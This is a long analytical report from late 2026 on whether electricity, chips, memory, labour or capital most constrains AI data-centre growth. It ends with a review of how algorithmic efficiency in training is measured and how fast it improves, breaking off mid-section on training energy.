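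Recent auctions in PJM's region show how slowly supply can respond to price. Electricity suppliers there pay power plants to be available at peak times. The total bill rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in 2025, according to Works in Progress. Yet PJM's auction in July 2026, for the year starting in mid-2028, attracted only about 525 MW of new resources. Forecast demand for that year had risen by about 2,000 MW. Turbines take three to seven years to arrive, so few companies could have promised a new gas plant in time.

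Crosier and colleagues point out that each new power plant lowers the price its owner's other plants receive, so a company may stop building while demand is still growing. A plant also takes years to finish, and the investment cannot be reversed if the forecast data centres are never built. In their simulation of the Texas grid, wholesale prices double over ten years if nobody builds new supply. The researchers assume that ordinary customers stop buying entirely at an average of $70 per megawatt-hour, and data centres only at $150. If these assumptions hold, AI companies could outbid households and factories during a shortage and leave them without electricity.

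### The comparison between 19% and 2%

The insurance broker Howden calculated that power to American data centres has grown by an average of 19% a year since 2000, while grid capacity has grown by 2% (Arshad, 2026, *A ‘mismatch in timing’*). TechRadar used these figures to warn that the AI boom could halt by 2030 (*US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*).

The two percentages have very different bases, because data centres took about 5% of American grid capacity in 2025. If the whole grid is 100 units, 19% growth in data centres adds 0.95 units of demand in a year, while 2% growth in the grid adds 2 units of capacity. The grid is therefore adding about twice as much capacity as the growth in data centres requires, and whether they get enough of it in the near term depends on how much other customers take.

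If both rates continue, data centres will need 11.9 units by 2030 and the grid will have 110.4. Data centres would take about two-thirds of the new capacity, and their share of total capacity would rise from 5% to almost 11%. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) gives a range of 9–17% for data centres' share of electricity consumption in the same year. Around 2030, data-centre demand would begin to grow by more each year than grid capacity. That is a serious problem for the 2030s, but it does not imply that AI will stop in 2030.

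The grid's recent growth is also a poor guide to how fast it could grow. American electricity use was almost flat between 2005 and 2023, so utilities had little reason to build. From the 1950s to the 1970s, as homes gained air conditioning and refrigerators, electricity use grew by 5% a year or more. The IEA forecasts growth of 2% a year until 2030, which is twice the average rate from 2016 to 2025, according to Axios. But Rob Gramlich, head of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Fortune that utilities are out of practice at building after 25 years of slow growth.

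Howden also calculated that to keep their share of the grid at 5% until 2030, data centres would have to get up to 58% of their power elsewhere, or about 110 GW. This implies that they would need about 190 GW in total, well above the 148 GW of grid connections that Smith and colleagues expect American data centres to need. The share doesn't have to stay at 5%, and Howden considers the scenario unlikely.

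### The United States, Europe and China

The effects of data-centre demand differ widely between American regions. HEC Paris estimates that if nobody built new generation for the planned data centres, higher electricity prices would reduce output in the rest of the economy by only 0.07% of GDP in 2035. But wholesale prices in Texas, Virginia and the Carolinas would rise by 20–40%. Texas would lose twice as much output as Virginia and the Carolinas, despite adding 40% less data-centre demand, because it has less spare low-cost capacity.

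Some utilities have begun to remove speculative projects from their queues. After Ohio Power required large customers to make financial commitments, requests fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW, according to BloombergNEF. The utility now has a better idea of which new lines to build, although the requirement did not add any.

Europe also has long waits, and its governments and grid companies are choosing more deliberately who gets connected. BloombergNEF reports that Spain ranks applications by sustainability and Germany puts more weight on how ready a project is, while the French power company EDF considers price when it offers sites to developers. In Ireland, new data centres must provide their own generation and match 80% of their annual demand with additional renewable energy. This will probably lead to more gas plants as well as wind and solar farms. Most of these policies are too new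 to show whether they speed up connections.

China added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, compared with 51 GW in the United States, according to ruima's *AI’s Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently*. Capacity figures exaggerate the difference where the new plants are solar farms, which produce much less energy per GW than a gas plant running steadily. But China also generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. Anthropic says that Chinese construction permits typically take three to six months. David Fishman, an expert on Chinese electricity, told Fortune (2025) that the supply of power for AI is not in question in China.

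The bank Macquarie estimated that China's AI sector will need only 1–5% as much power by 2030 as the country added in the previous five years, compared with 50–70% for the United States. But China's chips are less efficient. Huawei's CloudMatrix system uses 2.3 times as much energy per FLOP as Nvidia's GB200. Even at a subsidised Chinese price of 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, against an American industrial average of 9.1 cents, electricity for CloudMatrix costs about 40% more per FLOP than for the GB200. If these chips raised China's power needs 2.3-fold, Macquarie's highest estimate for the country would rise to only about 12%.

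### Local opposition

American data centres now face organised resistance. On 3 November 2026, voters rejected data-centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Arshad. Such votes tend to take place where opponents are already active, so they overstate opposition elsewhere. But a University of Pennsylvania survey that summer found that 61% of American adults, and 70% of those under 30, opposed new data centres in their area.

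Electricity bills are a major reason. Cornell University researchers estimated that data centres raised wholesale prices in 2025 by nearly 20% in California's southern Bay Area and by almost 17% around Dallas and Fort Worth. Across four grids, data centres paid only $3.12 billion of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs that their growth caused.

The effect on household bills is less clear. Wholesale prices make up only 30–50% of a typical bill. A 2025 Berkeley study cited by Ostrovsky found that states where electricity use grew faster tended to have lower average retail prices. More customers can lower prices by sharing the fixed cost of an existing grid, but they raise prices once utilities have to expand it. In PJM's region, wholesale prices rose by 76% in the year to early 2026, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres.

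Governments have so far mostly tried to make developers pay for their own power supply. In July 2026, the White House expanded a voluntary pledge by large data-centre operators to fund the generation and grid infrastructure they need. In August, Delaware became the first state to require data centres to bring their own power. In October, a state senator in Virginia, where data centres already use more than a quarter of the electricity, went further and proposed a three-year statewide halt to new ones.

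Developers who lose one site can look for another, but the alternatives may be more expensive. In the HEC Paris researchers' projections, moving a fifth of planned American demand to New York and California raised data centres' electricity bills by about 40%. That would add $34 billion a year to a projected national bill of $85 billion. Developers would also have to start the wait for permits and a grid connection again.

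## Whether electricity is scarcer than chips, memory and money

Long waits for electricity hold back AI only if developers already have the chips, memory and money to use that electricity. In April 2024, Musk still called chips the big constraint, while Zuckerberg thought the chip shortage was easing. Since then, executives and analysts have named power, labour, memory or capital as the scarcest input.

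### Chips waiting for power

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company's main shortage was no longer chips. When the investor Brad Gerstner asked him about the chance of a surplus of computing capacity within two or three years, he answered that the biggest issue was power and "the ability to get the builds done fast enough close to power", and that otherwise a company might own chips it could not plug in, according to Techzine's *Satya Nadella*. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity* quotes him as saying he had no "warm shells", meaning finished buildings with power and other infrastructure in place. On 4 November, Dantonio (2025) called this a striking admission in *Microsoft Struggles with Power Constraints for New AI Hardware*.

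Microsoft's binding constraint was powered buildings, because more chips would not have raised its output. More electricity would have helped only where a building was ready to use it. Elsewhere, Microsoft needed electricians and cooling equipment as much as a bigger grid connection.

In October 2026, Business Insider reported, citing internal Amazon documents and a recording of a staff meeting, that Amazon was keeping racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips in warehouses because the data centres they were meant for had room for more racks but too little power to switch them on. Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion of these racks in August and about $3 billion a month after that, according to 龙's article *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. An Amazon spokesperson replied that the company normally stores hardware near a site until power is ready.

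Amazon's warehoused racks are evidence that both chips and power were scarce. The subtitle of TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) is "chips are easy to buy, power is not", but Amazon had begun to take ownership of racks before they reached a data centre, reportedly to stop competitors from getting them. It would have had little reason to do so if chips were easy to buy.

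The idle racks are probably a small part of the total. In Epoch AI's example of a 10 GW training network, servers cost about $15 billion per GW. At that price, the roughly $11 billion of racks Amazon expected from August to October would need about 0.7 GW. Even if all of them were idle, that would equal only about 5% of the 13.9 GW that Amazon's data centres have in operation.

Some sites have also lost customers because they had no power. Nscale, a British data-centre company, planned a 50 MW site at Loughton, near London, with 23,040 GB300 chips for Microsoft. *Microsoft's 23,040-Chip Data Center Stalled on a Power Problem* (Lango, 2026) reports that Microsoft withdrew in October 2026 after grid officials said that enough power might not arrive until the 2030s. The two companies are still working together on much larger projects in Texas and Portugal. Power was the limiting factor at Loughton,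 but Microsoft could put its chips elsewhere. Similarly, the two Santa Clara data centres that might sit empty are evidence that a lack of power delays sites, but not that it leaves chips idle.

Data-centre companies say that labour is a bottleneck as well as power. At a conference in New Delhi on 13 October 2026, executives from NTT Data, Brookfield and Infosys discussed what was slowing construction. NTT Data's chief executive, Abhijit Dubey, called talent the bottleneck that nobody talks about, and said that an American electrician now earns about $200,000 a year. *Data centre firms say the AI bottleneck is now power and labour* (Stan, 2026) also reports his estimate that the right equipment can take 42 weeks to obtain. Amazon is paying for workers' housing in West Texas because the area has too few plumbers and electricians.

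### How many chips sit in warehouses?

In *Where're All The AI Chips?*, Zitron (2026), a critic of the AI industry, argues that Nvidia's revenue growth comes almost entirely from speculative purchases of chips that buyers take years to install.

The article's main example is Microsoft. Data from a source suggested the company had about 2.2 million AI chips, which were worth about $50 billion and had a capacity of about 2 GW. Bloomberg later reported that only about 2 GW of Microsoft's 12 GW of data-centre capacity was centred on AI chips. Microsoft had said it was adding about a gigawatt every quarter, so Zitron concludes that most of its chips are probably in storage.

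The capacity figures alone do not show that electricity is scarcer than chips. Some of the gigawatts Microsoft added may power conventional servers, which AI agents also use heavily. Zitron could not at first confirm whether the 2.2 million chips included those reserved for OpenAI. The Guardian published the same count in August and asked whether a shortage of chips was holding Microsoft back, which is nearly the opposite reading.

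Zitron also uses company accounts, where equipment that a company has bought but not yet put to use appears as "construction in progress." Zitron counts $374 billion of these assets and estimates that more than $200 billion is GPUs. The category also covers unfinished buildings, electrical equipment, and racks that engineers are installing or testing, so it is hard to know how much of the total is stored chips.

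Even if the $200 billion estimate is right, it implies a wait of months rather than years. The average wait is roughly the value of the uninstalled chips divided by the rate at which companies buy them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will spend $770 billion on capital expenditures this year. If servers take five-eighths of that, as in the 10 GW example, these companies buy about $480 billion of servers a year, so $200 billion is about five months of purchases. This is only a rough estimate because the $200 billion and $770 billion figures may cover different companies.

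A five-month wait is long but could be mostly routine. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year cut this to weeks. Chip makers may also record a sale before a cloud company receives the chips, for example when they sell to a firm that assembles servers. Sales are growing so fast that, on Epoch AI's estimates, even a three-month lag would have left a fifth of the computing capacity sold by the end of 2025 not yet in operation. Zitron's claim would be stronger if the average wait kept growing after companies had finished assembling and testing the servers.

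### Memory and chip supply

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. The IEA reported in 2026 that an HBM shortage had developed over the previous six months, and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. A shortage of HBM limits how many AI chips manufacturers can finish, however much electricity their customers have.

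Memory also limits what a finished chip can do, especially in inference. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can read 576 terabytes per second, so reading the whole model takes about 0.87 milliseconds. The rack has to repeat this for each new token in a response, but one reading can serve many users at once.

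When a rack serves few users, its processors finish the arithmetic early and wait for data from memory. As more users share each read from memory, the arithmetic takes longer, and it becomes the bottleneck at about 870 users per rack in Epoch AI's simplified model. Below that number, faster memory would produce more tokens, but faster processors would not. The amount of useful work a megawatt yields can therefore depend on the memory attached to the chips.

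Epoch AI estimates that the world's inference capacity at a fixed model size is growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens is growing about tenfold. The demand figure comes from imperfect proxies, such as Google's token counts. Many tokens also come from models smaller than Kimi K2.6, so the shortage may be less severe than the two rates suggest. But companies already ration access by limiting how much subscribers can use and sending easy questions to smaller models, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

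Rental prices also point to scarcity. Renting one of Nvidia's B200 chips for an hour cost $4.29 at its low in January 2026 and $6.01 in October, close to the record of $6.11 set in March. A rented chip is already installed and powered, so a shortage of either chips or power would raise the price. Prices for uninstalled chips and for empty buildings with power would better distinguish a chip shortage from a power shortage.

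Chip production is rising quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. The newer chips are also faster, so the total computing power shipped doubled, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

The supply of powered buildings may soon rise even faster. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) found more than 24 GW in advanced construction at 40 campuses, all due for delivery in 2027. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centres with satellite images and official filings. Gerstner doubted SemiAnalysis' forecast of 43 GW of new capacity in 2027 and guessed 25 GW. Even 25 GW would be almost as much as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 need, which is 30 GW. If most of the new sites serve AI, as the forecast suggests, the main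 shortage could shift from power back to chips.

### Money

Building and equipping 43 GW of data centers would cost about $1 trillion at the $24 billion per GW in Epoch AI's 10 GW example. That is roughly the whole projected capital spending of the largest cloud companies in 2027. At $50 billion per GW, the upper estimate from Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang, it would cost more than $2 trillion. The Information uses Huang's figure to argue that capital is becoming the primary bottleneck.

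Some of the richest companies can no longer pay for this spending from current income. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left from its operations after capital spending, fell to minus $7.6 billion in figures published in July 2026. Prasad Kalyanaraman, the executive responsible for its AI infrastructure, expects it to stay negative for the next few years. Amazon has also tried to sell about $8 billion of Nvidia chips to outside investors and rent them back. The IEA concludes that data-centre growth now depends on capital markets, and therefore on investors' expectations. BloombergNEF found that three of the four largest cloud companies lost market value after their latest earnings reports because investors worried about spending commitments.

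AI developers have still found lenders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines a $50 billion building plan that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. By August 2026, Epoch AI could identify nearly $50 billion of debt connected to the plan.

About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders, who can claim the equipment if the payments stop. Broadcom, which sells the chips, has promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the loans.

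Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest portion with Broadcom's support, but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without it. The lenders without that support are also repaid last, so Broadcom's promise explains only part of the gap. Paying the extra 2.75 percentage points on all $30 billion would cost Anthropic about $0.8 billion a year. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending almost $40 billion a year on computing, so it could afford the higher interest if lenders were still willing to lend.

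Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres with 1.43 GW of IT power. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent them for Anthropic's use, and Google has promised to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in computing capacity. Later lending supports this conclusion. The news site Forkast counted $71 billion of private credit for Anthropic's chips within two months.

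But Epoch AI studied only one fast-growing developer, Anthropic, and most of Anthropic's chip loans depend on support from Broadcom, a supplier that profits from the deal. If demand for AI collapsed, Anthropic might stop paying just as Broadcom's own sales were falling. The International Monetary Fund calls this wrong-way risk. It counted 14 circular deals since 2023, in which firms put about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt into weaker AI companies and secured $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. These deals can keep money plentiful for years and then cause a sudden shortage.

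Executives also disagree about whether capital is a limit. Dubey told the New Delhi conference that it was not a problem, but Stan notes that the head of Broadcom had said the previous day that it might be the tightest limit. Another billion dollars would not help an Amazon site that has racks but no power, though it could let a smaller cloud company with an empty, powered building buy chips.

### Can money solve the power problem?

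In December 2025, Epoch AI argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think, because developers can afford expensive ways to get it sooner. SemiAnalysis says that a power plant for an isolated data centre with 1 GW of IT power costs about $5 billion and that selling inference can bring in $100 billion per GW per year. At that rate, revenue would match the plant's cost in less than three weeks.

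The $100 billion applies only to capacity that serves paying customers, and is far more than a company earns per GW across all its capacity. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $47 billion in May 2026. An OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, which implies at most about $34 billion per GW. Even at that rate, revenue would match the plant's cost within two months. This comparison leaves out other expenses, but it explains why developers accept inefficient generators if they arrive early.

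By contrast, CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* argues that electricity is the tightest constraint on American computing capacity. A developer can ship chips to wherever there is power, but it cannot easily move a grid connection. Works in Progress also calls electricity the primary bottleneck, and notes that the median wait to connect a power plant has more than doubled since 2005. A lack of unused chips in warehouses would not disprove this view, since developers that expect long waits for power may order fewer chips.

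A planned Oracle campus in New Mexico shows how difficult it can be to bypass the grid by paying for a separate power supply. The campus was to run on gas turbines, but the state's environment department found that their possible emissions were too close to a legal threshold. In April 2026 Oracle switched to fuel cells, which were expected to pollute less but still needed gas from a new pipeline. The state had refused in March to let that pipeline cross its land, and federal regulators began a full review of it in May. Oracle said in June that it would deliver the site in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis expects the first power in 2029.

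Such cases do not seem typical of projects already under way. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) disputes the claim that nearly half of the 12 GW planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation. It traces the claim to a dataset in which only about 5 GW of that capacity was under construction. By its count, the two largest cloud companies were together building more than 5 GW. Many of the delayed projects had no equipment on order or no grid agreement, and had little chance of opening in 2026 anyway.

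In the six months to June, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 by only about 1% for the largest cloud companies' own sites, and by less than 5% for sites they rent. This suggests that power shortages were not getting much worse than the firm had expected, although the forecast already allowed for many ordinary delays, and a stable forecast is weaker evidence than finished buildings.

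The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. CSIS and Works in Progress are right that waits for power delay many sites, but developers keep finding other sites and other power sources, for the economic reasons Epoch AI gives. For the United States in 2026, the evidence suggests that a power shortage is slowing growth rather than capping it.

### Who gains from naming power as the obstacle

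Several of the people who call power the bottleneck stand to benefit if others believe it. Nadella made the claim when asked about a possible glut of computing capacity, and a power shortage is a more comforting explanation for idle chips than weak demand. Companies that own sites with power, such as Brookfield, can charge more if customers think such sites are scarce.

Sellers of electrical equipment gain too. In an article on the Loughton site, Lango recommends shares in Eaton, GE Vernova, Vertiv and Quanta Services, and the IEA finds that the market value of turbine and electrical-equipment makers has become more closely tied to AI. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, uses the shortage to argue for policies to increase the electricity supply. Chip makers also benefit from more power, because customers with unused chips in storage may stop ordering more.

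Those who play down the problem are not neutral either. SemiAnalysis sells its data-centre forecasts to investors and technology companies, so it has a reason to present rival estimates as careless. Amazon's internal documents are more persuasive than most public statements because employees wrote them for colleagues who had to find somewhere to put the server racks.

### How the scarcest input changes

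As soon as a company relieves one constraint, another can become the binding one. If the hypothetical firm Northfield got the full 46 MW for its 33,000 chips, it would next need more chips. Different companies and sites are also short of different things at the same time.

| Place | Time | Scarcest input |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Late 2025 | Finished buildings with power |
| Nebius' site in New Jersey | Late 2025 | Installed cooling equipment |
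| AI chip makers | 2026 | High-bandwidth memory |
| Some Amazon data centres | Autumn 2026 | Power for racks already delivered |
| Oracle's site in New Mexico | 2026 | A permitted gas pipeline |
| Loughton, near London | October 2026 | A grid connection |

The cloud company Nebius expected its first 50 MW in New Jersey by September 2025. The building's shell went up quickly, but late deliveries and slow installation of the cooling equipment pushed completion to early 2026. In Denmark the obstacle is the grid. Its operator stopped accepting new connections in March 2026. Projects in its queue totaled about 60 GW, while the country's peak demand is about 7 GW.

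China has the reverse problem. Rui Ma, an analyst of Chinese technology, toured the country's AI centres in 2025 and found that people treated the availability of energy "as a given", according to Fortune. Computing capacity is much scarcer there. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's large AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

### The two-year predictions in late 2026

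Predictions of higher costs and delays have come true. Amazon, Microsoft and Nscale have had to change their plans because electricity was delivered late. Kalyanaraman told staff that Amazon expects demand to exceed its capacity in 2027. The company had once promised its chief executive, Andy Jassy, that the shortage would be over by then.

The predicted site limit has not arrived. Colossus 2 has several times the power that the largest training run appears to need.

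Musk's prediction that chips would pile up is partly right, since Amazon had racks it could not switch on. But the known cases are a small share of the total, and neither they nor Zitron's accounts show that the industry as a whole produces more chips than it can power.

AI capability has kept improving, contrary to the claim that it would stop. Epoch AI estimates from chip sales that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked above all other models on Epoch AI's index of capabilities.

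## How algorithmic efficiency is measured and how fast it improves

AI models improve partly because developers use more computation and partly because they get better performance from each FLOP. Central estimates of the second effect range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, but they do not all measure the same quantity.

### Effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. For language models, researchers often measure performance by test loss, the average error when a model predicts text it did not see in training. If an old method needs 3 × 10^25 FLOP to reach a certain test loss and a new method needs 10^25, the new method is three times as efficient.

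Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If a new method needs a third as much compute as the old one to produce an equally good model, a developer who uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP with the new method has an effective compute of 9 × 10^25 FLOP. If training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, as EPRI found for the largest models, and algorithmic efficiency grows 2.8-fold a year, effective compute grows almost 12-fold a year.

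This calculation assumes that a threefold advantage in a small run is still threefold in a very large one. Much of the dispute about the rate of progress concerns that assumption.

### Fitting a scaling law to past models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the best-known estimate. They collected data on about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, including how well each one predicted text from Wikipedia or from an older collection called the Penn Treebank. Ho and colleagues added the date to an ordinary scaling law, so that each parameter and token counts for more in a later model:

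**loss = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective tokens)^β**

Effective parameters and effective tokens are the actual counts, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially over time. If a 2022 model has as many parameters and tokens as a 2018 model but a lower loss, the researchers attribute the difference to better algorithms. They tried about 90 versions of the equation and preferred those that best predicted the loss of models not used for fitting.

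Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the two growth rates add. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective tokens every 12, effective compute would double every 8. The estimated doubling time was 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. Rounded to eight months, this is the 2.8-fold yearly gain mentioned earlier. Growth in training compute still contributed more to the models' improvement than better algorithms did.

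The equation treats all developers as equally skilled at any given date, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true growth might be up to nine times slower. An exponential growth rate nine times lower would mean a yearly gain of about 12% instead of 2.8-fold. Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter from February 2026. Newer data also widened the study's confidence interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

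### Training with and without past innovations

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested past innovations directly. They trained small transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, with older components in place of modern ones, and measured how much more computation each version needed to reach the same loss.

Most of the innovations individually improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to transformers, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have given a 21.7-fold gain, so combining results from separate experiments this way can greatly overstate progress.

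Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that algorithmic efficiency improved about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gap to scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, but 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The transformer's loss falls faster as computation increases, so its advantage grows.

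The researchers extrapolated these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model's training compute in 2023. At that scale, they estimate three gains:

- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with early transformers
- 3.7-fold from a better balance between parameters and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling
- 2.6-fold from the other innovations they examined

The product is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year over eleven years. The 22,000-fold figure works out to 2.5-fold a year over the same period, so the annual rates differ much less than the totals.

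*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research group Forethought, explains that if one old algorithm's advantage grows with scale, efficiency can seem to improve every year without any new inventions. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains the same kind of transformer with more computation each year. The transformer is a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters for each token. Its efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

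The weak point of the 2023 figure is that it extrapolates more than 100,000 times beyond the data, since the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. A small error in the measured slope would change the figure considerably. If the finding holds at large scale, it strengthens the earlier concern that a power shortage would slow the search for better algorithms, because some of the best methods might look unimpressive in small experiments.

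### Recent estimates

Since 2024, programmers have competed to train a small language model to a fixed test loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, by a researcher who also worked on the LSTM experiments, compares their records with the methods of 2019. With the model's size and data fixed, efficiency has improved about 1.6-fold a year. Better data and better use of it might raise the rate to 2.2-fold. Some of the competitors' techniques may work only in models of this size.

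Comparisons of finished models give higher rates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates models' capabilities from their test scores and examines how much compute they took to train. Its main estimate is a 6-fold gain in efficiency each year, with a range of 2-fold to 50-fold across model families. Two other methods in the paper give 10-fold and 20-fold.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that reaches each capability level with the least training compute. A weighted average across levels gives a 60-fold gain each year, but the weights are subjective. Epoch AI lists the median as 16-fold and the author's overall guess as 20-fold.

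With so few models to compare, an estimate of yearly progress based on a single pair can be absurd. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly, and used about a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would improve about 240-million-fold in a year.

Catch-up estimates also include savings that the first developer to reach a capability can't use. One such saving comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. But someone had to train BERT first, so the two models together took 103% of BERT's compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, but does little to help a developer train a model better than any before it.

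*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures progress by how long a task takes people when models can complete it with a 50% success rate. The paper estimates how much effective compute must have grown to explain the increase in task length, then removes the growth in training compute. This leaves a gain in algorithmic efficiency of about 3.5-fold a year, including improvements made after pretraining. However, the paper bases its assumed link between compute and task length on only two families of models.

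After reviewing the evidence, Ho guessed that efficiency improves about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. This guess also covers improvements after pretraining. Over the six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek V3, it would imply a million-fold gain, although the two models' designs are fairly similar. Ho thinks better training data explains much of the gain.

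*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* gives data quality a smaller role. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 model on one test after training on fewer than 30 billion tokens, compared with an estimated 100 billion for the original. But OpenAI had probably trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, so some of the saving came from using data more efficiently rather than from higher-quality data. The article estimates that better data alone improved efficiency by perhaps 2-fold to 4-fold over the whole period.

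| Estimate | Method | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | Training records for a small model, with fixed data | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Scaling law fitted to past models | 2.8-fold |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Length of tasks completed | 3.5-fold |
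| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Capability scores of finished models | 6-fold |
| Epoch AI | Ho's judgement, including post-training | 10-fold |
| MIRI | Least compute at each capability level | 60-fold |

A developer of a new leading model cannot count on the 60-fold rate, because no better model exists to learn from. The low estimates understate progress because they leave out reinforcement learning and most improvements in data. A gain of several-fold a year is plausible, but the evidence does not show whether it is closer to twofold or tenfold.

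### Training compute, energy per task and price

Some of the most striking efficiency figures are for using AI models rather than training them. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year through combined improvements in software and hardware. Roodman (2026) finds in *The plunging price of thought* that the price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

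The cost of reaching a particular level of performance can fall much faster than average. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that in January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model cost about 30 cents per question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less, according to Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. That is roughly an 80-fold fall each year. Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends* had earlier found rates from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

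None of these rates measures algorithmic efficiency in training. A developer can reduce the compute needed to run a model by using more compute to train it. For example, a model with 50 billion parameters trained on 6 trillion tokens might perform as well as one with 100 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP for the smaller model and 1.2 × 10^24 for the larger one. The smaller model takes 50% more compute to train but half as much to generate each token.

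Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, need less pretraining compute to reach a given level of performance, but their inference is substantially more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

Energy per task is also a poor guide to total energy use, because people change the tasks they give to AI. The IEA calculates that replacing all conventional internet searches with simple AI text queries would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of data centres' current consumption. But reasoning, video generation and work by AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request.

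Prices are a less direct measure of electricity use. At $50 per megawatt-hour, electricity makes up only 6–8% of the yearly cost of the gigawatt-scale data centres described earlier, so a 13-fold fall in price must come mostly from other changes. Some of these, such as getting more answers from each chip, also save energy, but others, such as lower profit margins, do not.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to separate these causes. It finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. It then looks only at open models, to remove the effects of competition, and divides out the falling price of hardware. This leaves a gain of about threefold a year from better algorithms.

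*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that this figure is close to two others, Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving time and a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because *The Price of Progress* measures the cost of running models, while Ho and colleagues measure the computation needed to pretrain them, and the two could easily improve at different rates.

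### Why saving FLOP may not save as many joules

Training uses electricity for more than arithmetic. Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *The Energy Consumption of Transformer Fine-Tuning*, divides the energy of one training step into three parts:

**energy = (joules per FLOP × FLOP) + (joules per byte × bytes moved to and from memory) + fixed overhead**

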